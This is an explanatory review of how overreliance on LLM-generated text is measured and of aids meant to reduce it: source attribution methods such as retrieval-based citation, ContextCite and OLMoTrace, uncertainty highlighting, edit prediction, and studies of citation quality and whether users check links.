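# Reducing overreliance on LLM-generated text: source attribution, uncertainty highlighting and edit prediction

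## What overreliance is and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text, such as answers, summaries, translations or code, in response to a request. Most of what current models write is correct, but some of it is wrong and reads just as well. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, while underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

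*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it looks like the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular suggestion. An aid can therefore change how people feel about a model without changing their decisions.

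### How a language model produces text

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the request and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one, with more probable tokens drawn more often. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. Many current systems also write working notes or fetch web pages before they answer, and these become part of the text used to compute later probabilities.

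Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Estonia is". The model might give "Tallinn" a probability of 0.92 and "Riga" 0.01, and spread the rest over "the", "located" and thousands of other tokens. If the model outputs "Tallinn", that token's generation probability is 0.92. The joint probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36. These probabilities measure how likely a continuation is, not whether it is true. "Located" could begin a true sentence despite its low probability, and a popular misconception can have a high probability.

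### Why people accept wrong text

A model produces errors, such as a false date, by this same procedure, in equally good grammar and at the same speed as correct text. The newest models still make errors. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of easy questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question.

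*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about fifty papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy. Judging accuracy by the quality of the prose makes some sense with a human author, since careless prose and careless facts often go together, but an LLM writes well whether or not its facts are right.

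Verifying an output means comparing it with something outside it, such as a cited page, a web search or a test, which can take longer than the model took to write the whole answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined real chat logs for visible signs of checking, using 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. About 32% of the answers invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address, so users seldom had a link to follow. The 28.7% figure is an imprecise measure of verification. It may count users who silently looked the claim up elsewhere as accepting it, and it includes users who only asked the same model "Are you sure?"

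Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. If a model is right 97% of the time, a reader who verifies everything does about 33 checks for each error found, and after thirty checks that find nothing, skipping the next is tempting. Automation researchers use the term complacency for this decline in checking. Automation bias is the related tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, list both among the causes of overreliance, along with the belief that the system is superior. They also describe the reverse, algorithm aversion, in which people discount a machine's advice because it comes from a machine.

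*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience corrects overreliance. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an LLM that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned from it, and the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the consistently wrong one. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one. Most everyday uses of an LLM are closer to the condition without feedback, because users aren't told afterwards whether the output was correct.

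### One answer or two

Researchers usually give people difficult questions and AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong. They prepare or select the advice beforehand, so they know which pieces are wrong, and they compare groups that see the same advice with and without some aid.

In a one-stage design, the person sees the question and the AI's advice together and answers once. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used this design. The setting is fairly natural, but it doesn't record what the person would have answered before seeing the advice. If the final answer matches a wrong AI answer, the advice may have misled the person, or the person may already have held the same wrong belief.

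In the two-stage form, the person answers alone, sees the advice, then answers again, so researchers can compare the two answers. Psychologists had long used this design, called the judge-advisor system, to study advice between humans. It now dominates the field, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it. It is less realistic, because someone who asks an LLM for a draft letter has not written one first. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) defends the design on the ground that paid participants with no stake in the task will otherwise rely on the advice out of indifference, which inflates measured overreliance. That is a fair concern about one-stage results, but two-stage results may describe people who are more alert than most users.

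A less common design measures reliance without showing participants the agent's answer. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants in a trivia game saw only the opening of an agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", and chose between relying on it and looking the answer up later. Relying earned a point if the agent was right and lost one if it was wrong, while looking it up scored zero. This is closer to the choice users face in practice, where the alternative to believing the model is usually to check.

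### The measures

Four rates do most of the work. The first pair needs only the final answer:

- **Agreement rate when the AI is right** = final answers that match the AI ÷ all cases in which the AI was right
- **Agreement rate when the AI is wrong** = final answers that match the AI ÷ all cases in which the AI was wrong

The other pair comes from Schemmer and colleagues and needs the two-stage form, because it counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

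- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly discriminating person would score 1 on each.

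An invented example shows how these measures work. Three groups each answer 200 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right on 100 and wrong on 100. In each set of 100, people's first answers are right half the time. For simplicity, assume that people never change a first answer that matches the AI's. The first group has no aid, the second sees a stern warning on every AI answer, and the third sees marks that appear mostly on the AI's wrong answers.

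| | No aid | Warning on everything | Well-placed marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first (50 cases): switches to the AI | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| AI wrong, person right at first (50 cases): keeps own answer | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Agreement rate, AI right | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement rate, AI wrong | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| RAIR | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| RSR | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Final answers correct | 55% | 55% | 65% |

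In the group without an aid, when the AI is right, 50 of 100 people agree with it from the start and 40 of the other 50 switch to its answer. In total, 90 people agree with the AI, and RAIR is 40/50. When the AI is wrong, 50 of 100 people make the same error from the start and 30 of the other 50 abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In total, 80 people agree with the AI, and the 20 who keep their right answer give an RSR of 20/50.

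The blanket warning cuts agreement with wrong answers from 80% to 60% and doubles RSR. But it makes people equally reluctant to follow the AI when it is right, so they finish with the same number of correct answers as before. The well-placed marks produce the same two improved figures, so readers of a study that reported only results on wrong answers could not tell the good aid from the useless one. If the warning were so strong that nobody ever switched to the AI's answer, RSR would reach 100%, but RAIR would drop to zero and accuracy would fall to 50%, below that of the group with no aid.

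Pooling the cases hides the problem too. The agreement fraction in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is the share of all decisions that match the system. Here it is 85%, 65% and 75%, and the three groups can't be ranked from those numbers. Bo and colleagues instead divide RAIR by one minus RSR, and a ratio above 1 means that people follow good advice more readily than bad. The three groups score 1.3, 2 and 4. The blanket warning therefore improves the ratio without changing accuracy, which is a reason to report RAIR and RSR alongside it.

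Testing people on equal amounts of right and wrong advice also makes aids that encourage caution look better than they would with a more accurate AI. Schemmer and colleagues used a program that was right about 86% of hotel reviews, but chose their test items so that it was right on half. If people behaved as in the table but the AI were right 95% of the time, the group without an aid would get 86.5% of answers correct, the group with the blanket warning 68.5%, and the group with the marks 87.5%. An aid that looks harmless in the laboratory could therefore make people much less accurate when the model is good, and even a good aid would improve their accuracy only slightly.

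Separating the results by whether the advice was right or wrong can also change what a published gain means. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations made people follow advice somewhat more, and there was no sign that they helped people spot bad advice.

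Researchers define these terms differently, so comparing studies requires some care. Some count every final answer that matches the AI's wrong answer as overreliance, which gives a rate of 80% for the group without an aid. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the person started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one, which gives 30 of 50, or 60%. They also reserve "appropriate reliance" for cases where the person and AI together outperform either alone, a much stricter standard than the ordinary meaning.

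Scoring by outcome can also be unfair to the user. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), as Passi and colleagues relate, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible even when it errs, but an outcome score counts doing so as a mistake. Fok and Weld propose judging the user's strategy instead, by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the user. That standard suits a person deciding whether to use a tool, but an aid meant to expose individual errors should still be judged by outcome. Long texts raise a separate difficulty, because a report can be right in nineteen sentences and wrong in one, so acceptance or rejection has to be scored for each sentence or even each token.

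### Why decisions outweigh ratings, clicks and minutes

Questionnaires are easy to run, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected ratings of some kind. But ratings are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Ratings can also stay flat while behaviour changes. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had driven their program's verdict on a review, RAIR rose from 30% to 39%, while average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. In other cases, ratings change while behaviour hardly does. Zhou and colleagues found that a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of an agent's warmth by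 33% and of its competence by 8%, but reliance by less than 2%.

Satisfaction has a more basic flaw as a measure, because a person who accepts a false answer does not know it is false and may be satisfied with it. Confidence has the same flaw. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, it rose when an explanation accompanied a wrong answer.

Clicks and time spent at least measure behaviour, but they show only that a reader had a chance to catch an error. A reader can open a cited page, skim it, miss the contradiction and accept the claim with more confidence than before. Extra time might mean careful checking, confusion or more text to read. These measures help explain why decisions changed, once there is evidence that they did.

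### Three kinds of aid

Source attribution links a piece of generated text to the document said to support it or to be where it came from. Readers still have to judge the text themselves, but this takes less effort than an open-ended search if the document supports the statement. Uncertainty highlighting shows where the model is unsure by marking the words or passages that some method scores as likely to be wrong. A single confidence score or a phrase such as "I'm not certain" expresses uncertainty about the answer as a whole. Edit prediction, the newest approach, estimates the probability that a person will change or delete a given token, to show users what they may need to edit. Model confidence and edit probability can differ for the same word. For example, a programmer may rename a variable that the model generated with near certainty, and leave alone an unusual phrase in a comment that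 had a very low probability.

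## How systems attach sources to the text they generate

Source attribution is the most familiar of these aids because chatbots that search the web usually put links in their answers. Systems produce links in different ways. A link may lead to a page that was part of the model's input, a page that another program found after the model wrote the answer, or a training document that shares a phrase with the answer.

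### Retrieving pages and citing them while writing

In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual method in chatbots, a program finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next token. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a simple system of this kind:

1. The program divides a document collection, such as Wikipedia, into passages of 100 words.
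2. A retriever ranks the passages by relevance to the question. One common formula, BM25, counts the words that a passage shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Other retrievers compare numerical representations of meaning, which can match different wordings.
3. The program numbers the top five passages and gives them to the model with the question, two sample answers and an instruction to cite.
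4. The model writes its answer and generates citation numbers in brackets along the way, just as it generates words.

The output is a series of sentences with up to three citations each. Current chatbots follow the same outline but also choose when to search and what to search for, often over several rounds. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT's searches returned about 28 pages per answer, and the answer cited about four of them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined nine chatbots. All nine placed links within the text, and seven showed a preview when the pointer hovered over a link, but the 12 students in the user study seldom opened the links.

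The method can go wrong at each step. The retriever may miss the right passage. In one of Gao and colleagues' question sets, for example, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the required answers. Irrelevant passages may mislead the model, or the model may write something it learned in training that none of the passages contains. The model also generates the citation number the same way it generates the rest of the text. Nothing in the procedure compares the finished sentence with the passage, so the model can put a "[3]" after a sentence that passage 3 contradicts.

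### Citation recall and citation precision

To measure how often citations hold up, Gao and colleagues defined two scores:

- **Citation recall** = sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support ÷ all sentences
- **Citation precision** = citations that count ÷ all citations

A citation counts if the sentence's cited passages together fully support it and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. An invented answer about a bridge, with three sentences and four citations, illustrates the scores.

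| Sentence | Citation | Facts in the cited passage | Full support for the sentence? | Citation counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 and cost £2 million. | A | Opened in 1931, cost £2 million | Yes | Yes |
| | B | Opened in 1931 | | No |
| It carried trams until 1956. | C | Carried trams until 1965 | No | No |
| It closed to cars in 2004. | D | Closed to cars in 2004 | Yes | Yes |

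Two of the three sentences have full support, so citation recall is 67%. Two of the four citations count, so citation precision is 50%. Citation B doesn't count because passage B lacks the cost and passage A supports the sentence without it. If passage A had given only the cost, the sentence would have needed both passages, so both citations would have counted and precision would have been 75%.

Neither score measures truth. If passage D is wrong about 2004, the third sentence is false but still gets full marks. A true sentence without a citation lowers recall. A system could also score almost perfectly by copying the top passage and citing it. Gao and colleagues therefore also scored whether the answers were correct and well written.

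### How a program judges support

Checking thousands of citations by hand is expensive, so researchers use a program to decide whether a passage supports a sentence. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, a language model trained for natural language inference. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs 1 if the hypothesis follows from the premise and 0 otherwise. To compute recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a sentence into one premise and uses the sentence as the hypothesis. To compute precision, it repeats the test with each passage alone and with each passage left out.

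Gao and colleagues found that the program agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement was lower for precision because the program has no category for partial support. The human annotators had one, so they would have counted citation B, whose passage confirms half of the sentence, and put the example's precision at 75% instead of 50%.

These errors matter more when a system uses the checker to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one question set, this raised recall from 75.3% to 83.9% when measured by the checker, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% when judged by people. The human-judged gain was about half as large, probably because the procedure also selects answers that the checker wrongly passes.

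### Writing first and searching for support afterwards

In post-hoc attribution, a program takes a finished text, searches for a passage that matches each sentence, and attaches it as a citation. This works on text from any model, whether or not the model was given documents to work from. Google's Gemini app has a feature of this type that highlights parts of an answer and shows similar search results (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

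In Gao and colleagues' version, ChatGPT answered without any passages, and the retriever then picked the best match for each sentence from the top 100 passages for the question. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model cited passages as it wrote. On questions that called for longer explanations, it was 15.5% compared with 51.1%. Many correct sentences resembled none of the retrieved passages, but the program still attached the nearest match. The answers were not consistently worse. On the explanation questions, answers written without passages covered more of the expected claims (18.6%) than answers written with them (12.0%), because irrelevant passages distracted the model.

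These figures come from a 2023 model. Later work suggests that adding citations afterwards does little harm if the model wrote the answer from the passages. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), researchers removed the citations from answers by Llama 3.1 70B and had a much smaller model add new ones, using a small set of extra weights trained for this task. The two sets of citations had nearly the same F1 score, which combines recall and precision (59.8 for the small model, 59.7 for the large one). The small model had lower recall (54.8% against 61.4%) but higher precision (65.9% against 58.1%), so it left more sentences without full support but attached fewer bad citations.

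### Which parts of the context changed the output

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the terms corroborative attribution, for identifying sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, for identifying sources that caused the model to generate it. A passage that a program finds after the text is finished may support a sentence, but it cannot have caused the model to write it. A passage in the context may also support a sentence without having caused it. For example, a model that learned in training that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia might write the same sentence without the passage it cites.

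A source can also cause a statement without supporting it. Suppose the model wrote "1956" in the bridge example because it miscopied the "1965" in passage C. A search for support would find nothing, but a search for the cause would lead to passage C, where a reader could see the mistake.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for finding such causes. The input is the context, the question and the finished answer, and the output is a score for each sentence of the context. It works as follows:

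1. Remove a random selection of sentences from the context, giving each one an even chance of removal.
2. Compute the probability that the model would generate the original answer from what is left. The model does not write a new answer. It only assigns probabilities to the tokens of the old one.
3. Repeat with other random selections, for example 32 times.
4. Convert each probability *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but logits can take any value, which makes them easier to predict with a linear formula.
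5. Fit the formula logit ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was not, and so on. The weight *w*₁ is the first sentence's score.

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with a sentence present and 0.1 without it, regardless of what else is removed, the sentence gets a weight of 4.4, because removing it lowers the logit from 2.2 to −2.2. A sentence that makes no difference gets a weight of zero. To trace one statement instead of the whole answer, the program computes the probability of only that statement, given the part of the answer before it.

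In one example, the context had 98 sentences and the program ran only 32 trials. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 results, because many sets of weights would fit equally well. ContextCite uses a variant called LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In the example, two sentences accounted for almost all of the effect.

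Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives with two small models on three sets of tasks. One alternative ranked sentences by their similarity to the answer, which is roughly how post-hoc attribution finds matches. A model was also better at telling whether its answer was correct when the researchers gave it only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole context. When they hid a malicious instruction in the context, it received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

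ContextCite needs dozens of extra model runs per answer and access to token probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots often lack. It also adds up a separate weight for each sentence, which cannot fully describe sentences that duplicate each other. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. The method covers only the context, so if a statement came from the model's training, no sentence scores highly. This is a useful warning, but it does not tell the reader where the statement came from.

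### Matching the output to the training data

OLMoTrace highlights phrases in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. Liu and colleagues built it for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an example answer about the singer Celine Dion yields matches such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

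Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so the program uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the program looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in this order. The longest match must be next to that point, so the program compares the answer with only the entries just before and after it. It does this for every starting word in parallel and discards matches that lie inside longer ones.

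Most of the remaining matches are common phrases. The program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents with BM25 by relevance to the question and answer together. The slowest steps, finding the matches and fetching the documents, take about 4.5 seconds on average.

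Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output or evidence for it. A common sentence may appear in thousands of documents, and the program shows at most ten, chosen at random. A document may also quote a claim in order to refute it. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the matching documents included a link to the original web page. Readers can start checking the claim there, but they still have to decide whether the page is reliable.

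Because OLMoTrace finds only exact wording, small changes can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high each method ranked the true source. OLMoTrace also requires the full training data, so outsiders cannot apply it to models whose developers keep that data secret.

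### How good citations were in 2026

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is an early human evaluation of commercial chatbots with web search. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the chatbots' statements, according to the summary in *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

Seo and colleagues ran a much larger audit in March and April 2026. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected 112,000 responses. They downloaded the cited pages where they could. Their dataset, CITETRACE, has 761,495 usable pairs, each made up of a cited page and the part of the answer that cites it. An LLM judge rated each pair from 1 (the page supports none of the claims) to 5 (it supports all of them). On 200 samples, its ratings agreed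 closely with the majority view of three human annotators.

In 30.6% of the pairs, the rating was 1 or 2, meaning that the page had no support for the claims or only tangential evidence. Seo and colleagues describe these citations as distorting their sources, but in most of them (24.5% of all pairs) the page supported none of what the answer attributed to it. The 30.6% also excludes answers that distorted a source by reversing its claim or stating a hedged claim as certain, because these received a 3, which did not count as a failure.

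A partly overlapping 27.1% of citations led to a type of source unsuitable for the subject. Seo and colleagues scored each combination of subject and publisher type in advance, giving forum posts, for example, the top score for programming and the lowest for medicine. By this test, 38.3% of citations in medicine, law and finance were unsuitable, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. The test is rough, since it rejects a specialist's careful medical blog along with all other medical blogs. Seo and colleagues use the term "verified misguidance" for citations that lead to a real, accessible page that doesn't support the claim, is an unsuitable type of source, or has the wrong purpose, such as an advertisement cited to answer a factual question.

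Models that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations led to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% did not support the text they were attached to. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Some of the difference in support may come from how the researchers matched citations to text. Anthropic and Google supply the text that each citation covers. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took two sentences around each link, which may include claims that the link was never meant to support. Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on support for 18.0% of its citations, against 34.1% for its standard model, and gave half as many citations.

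Even a low failure rate affects many answers when each has several citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 12.7 citations per answer. It failed on support in 13.1% of its citations, but 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such failure.

Invented links are much rarer. Amani and colleagues tested every cited link in the donated conversations. If the server returned a "not found" error, they searched the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for an old copy. They classed the link as dead if they found one and as invented if they didn't. Among citations taken from search results, the share of invented links ranged from 0.3% for Grok to 2.0% for ChatGPT.

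Both findings can hold because one concerns whether the cited page exists and the other concerns whether it supports the sentence. Suppose an answer engine gives 100 citations and two of the addresses are invented. The other 98 lead to real pages, but if 30.6% of those pages don't support the sentences citing them, that adds about 30 bad citations. A reader who only checks that links open would miss these. CITETRACE contains only pages that the researchers could download, so it excludes invented addresses. Its lowest rating, "fabricated", refers to the claim, not the page.

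Neither rate is exact. Seo and colleagues could not download the pages behind 36.8% of citations, and the failures were most common among forums and blogs, so they regard their figures as lower bounds. Amani and colleagues could not classify about 8% to 10% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked the request or did not respond. Their count of invented addresses may also include real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them, which would explain why most of the addresses counted as invented came from the search engine's own results.

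A sentence can be true even if its citation does not support it. Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims and looked for support for each. The citation immediately after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system. For many of the other claims, the support was in a page cited elsewhere in the answer or one the system had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored lower for factual accuracy than claims supported by the attached citation (2.84 against 3.47 out of 5). The judge's decisions about support matched human ones 93% of the time, but that check covered only 30 examples, on which the human annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time.

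### Training models to cite where people want citations

A system also has to decide which sentences need a citation. Readers need enough citations to check the text, but too many make the important ones hard to find. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. They had 2,596 pairs after removing faulty items. People gave priority to medical claims, which they chose over vaguely worded sentences 76% of the time.

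Eleven models chose between the same pairs of sentences as people did. The best model agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, and the smallest on 50.0%, which is chance level. Most models chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did. People chose these sentences 58.7% of the time and Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time, perhaps because it had learned the label from Wikipedia. Models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the human rate.

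Ando and Harada then trained five models on about half of the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred option in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Agreement on the remaining pairs rose by an average of 5.76% relative to each model's starting level. Three models improved by 9% to 12%, while Llama 70B and Mistral Small got slightly worse. Llama 70B had started with the highest agreement of the five, so the training mainly helped models that started lower.

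Only one person judged each pair, so the data do not show how often two people would agree. A model that matches 63% of the choices may already have little room to improve. The task also covers only the placement of citations, so a model could learn to put a citation after every medical claim and still cite pages that do not support those claims.

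## Whether readers check the sources and reject wrong answers

A link can help readers catch an error only if they open it. Kim and colleagues set out two opposite predictions. Links may reduce overreliance because readers open the page, see that it contradicts the answer and reject the answer. Or links may increase overreliance because readers take them as a sign of credibility and accept the answer without opening anything.

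Source links can help some readers catch a wrong answer while leading others to trust it without checking. The overall effect depends on how many readers open the links, whether the linked pages can reveal the error, and how much the links increase trust among readers who don't open them.

### An experiment with accurate links

Kim and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight two-choice factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about 48% do). Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly, so most participants would need help. The help came from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

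Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details) and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves, and they never learned which answers were right.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
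| Agreement rate, AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreement rate, AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence in final answer (1–7), AI right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence in final answer (1–7), AI wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Opened a link, AI right | | | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a link, AI wrong | | | 27.9% | 22.1% |

When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right answers by about 6. The sources therefore made people more discriminating, whereas a blanket warning would have lowered both rates. Explanations raised both rates, so they made Theta more persuasive whether or not it was right. In the first column, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

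Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Adding sources to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, a smaller gain.

Which version is best depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and people finished with 52.6% correct answers when they saw only sources and 51.5% when they saw sources and an explanation. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, these figures would be about 71% and 77%, because the explanation would help people accept the many right answers. Leaving out the explanation would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

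Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People could notice these contradictions without opening a link, but they still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, and the wrong answers to those three questions may also have been easier to spot for other reasons.

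### Who opened the links

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% when there were no links.

The 37.0% is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to click. Someone who already doubts an answer is more likely to open a page, and also more likely to reject the answer without reading one. However, dozens of participants wrote afterwards that they had gone against Theta because the linked pages contradicted it. Even among those who opened a link, 63% gave the wrong answer. A reader who opens a page has to find the relevant line and may have to do arithmetic with it.

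Kim and colleagues saw the same mixture in an earlier study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. Across the study, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. In four other cases, they checked sources and still accepted the error. These participants checked sources more often than those in the experiment (63.8% against 25.8%), perhaps because a researcher was watching.

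The links in the main experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all were real and relevant, and that the pages were mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one had a fair chance of finding a fact that contradicted the wrong answer. By contrast, the 2026 audit by Seo and colleagues found that about 31% of citations gave little or no support to the text they were attached to. A careful reader may still take a missing fact as a warning, but can't learn the right answer from a page that omits it, and a page that repeats the error will seem to confirm it. Kim and colleagues suggest that bad links could even do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

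### Links as a badge of credibility

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", which describes the badge effect. The best way to test for this effect is to give people links that can't possibly support the answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, studied 303 people. Participants asked GPT-4 any ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers in brackets. Some people got citations to the top Google results for the answer, while others got random ones from the results for earlier participants' questions. Participants saw the web address only when they hovered over the number.

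Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the gain came with the first citation. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points above none.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but an increase of 0.13 points is weak evidence. Ratings had a standard deviation of more than two points, and the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave around ten. This makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. The average gap of 0.27 points between relevant and random citations is also suspiciously large. People who never hovered saw the same bracketed numbers in both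 groups, and people hovered on fewer than 10% of answers. Ratings of those answers would have had to fall by almost three points to produce the gap, and they fell by far less. Part of the gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups.

Checking a random citation seemed to remove its advantage. When people hovered over one, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, about the same as an answer with no citations. More generally, people rated answers lower when they checked the citations, perhaps because they checked the answers they already doubted. People who had just seen a citation with an address unrelated to their question did not rate the chatbot's next answers any lower.

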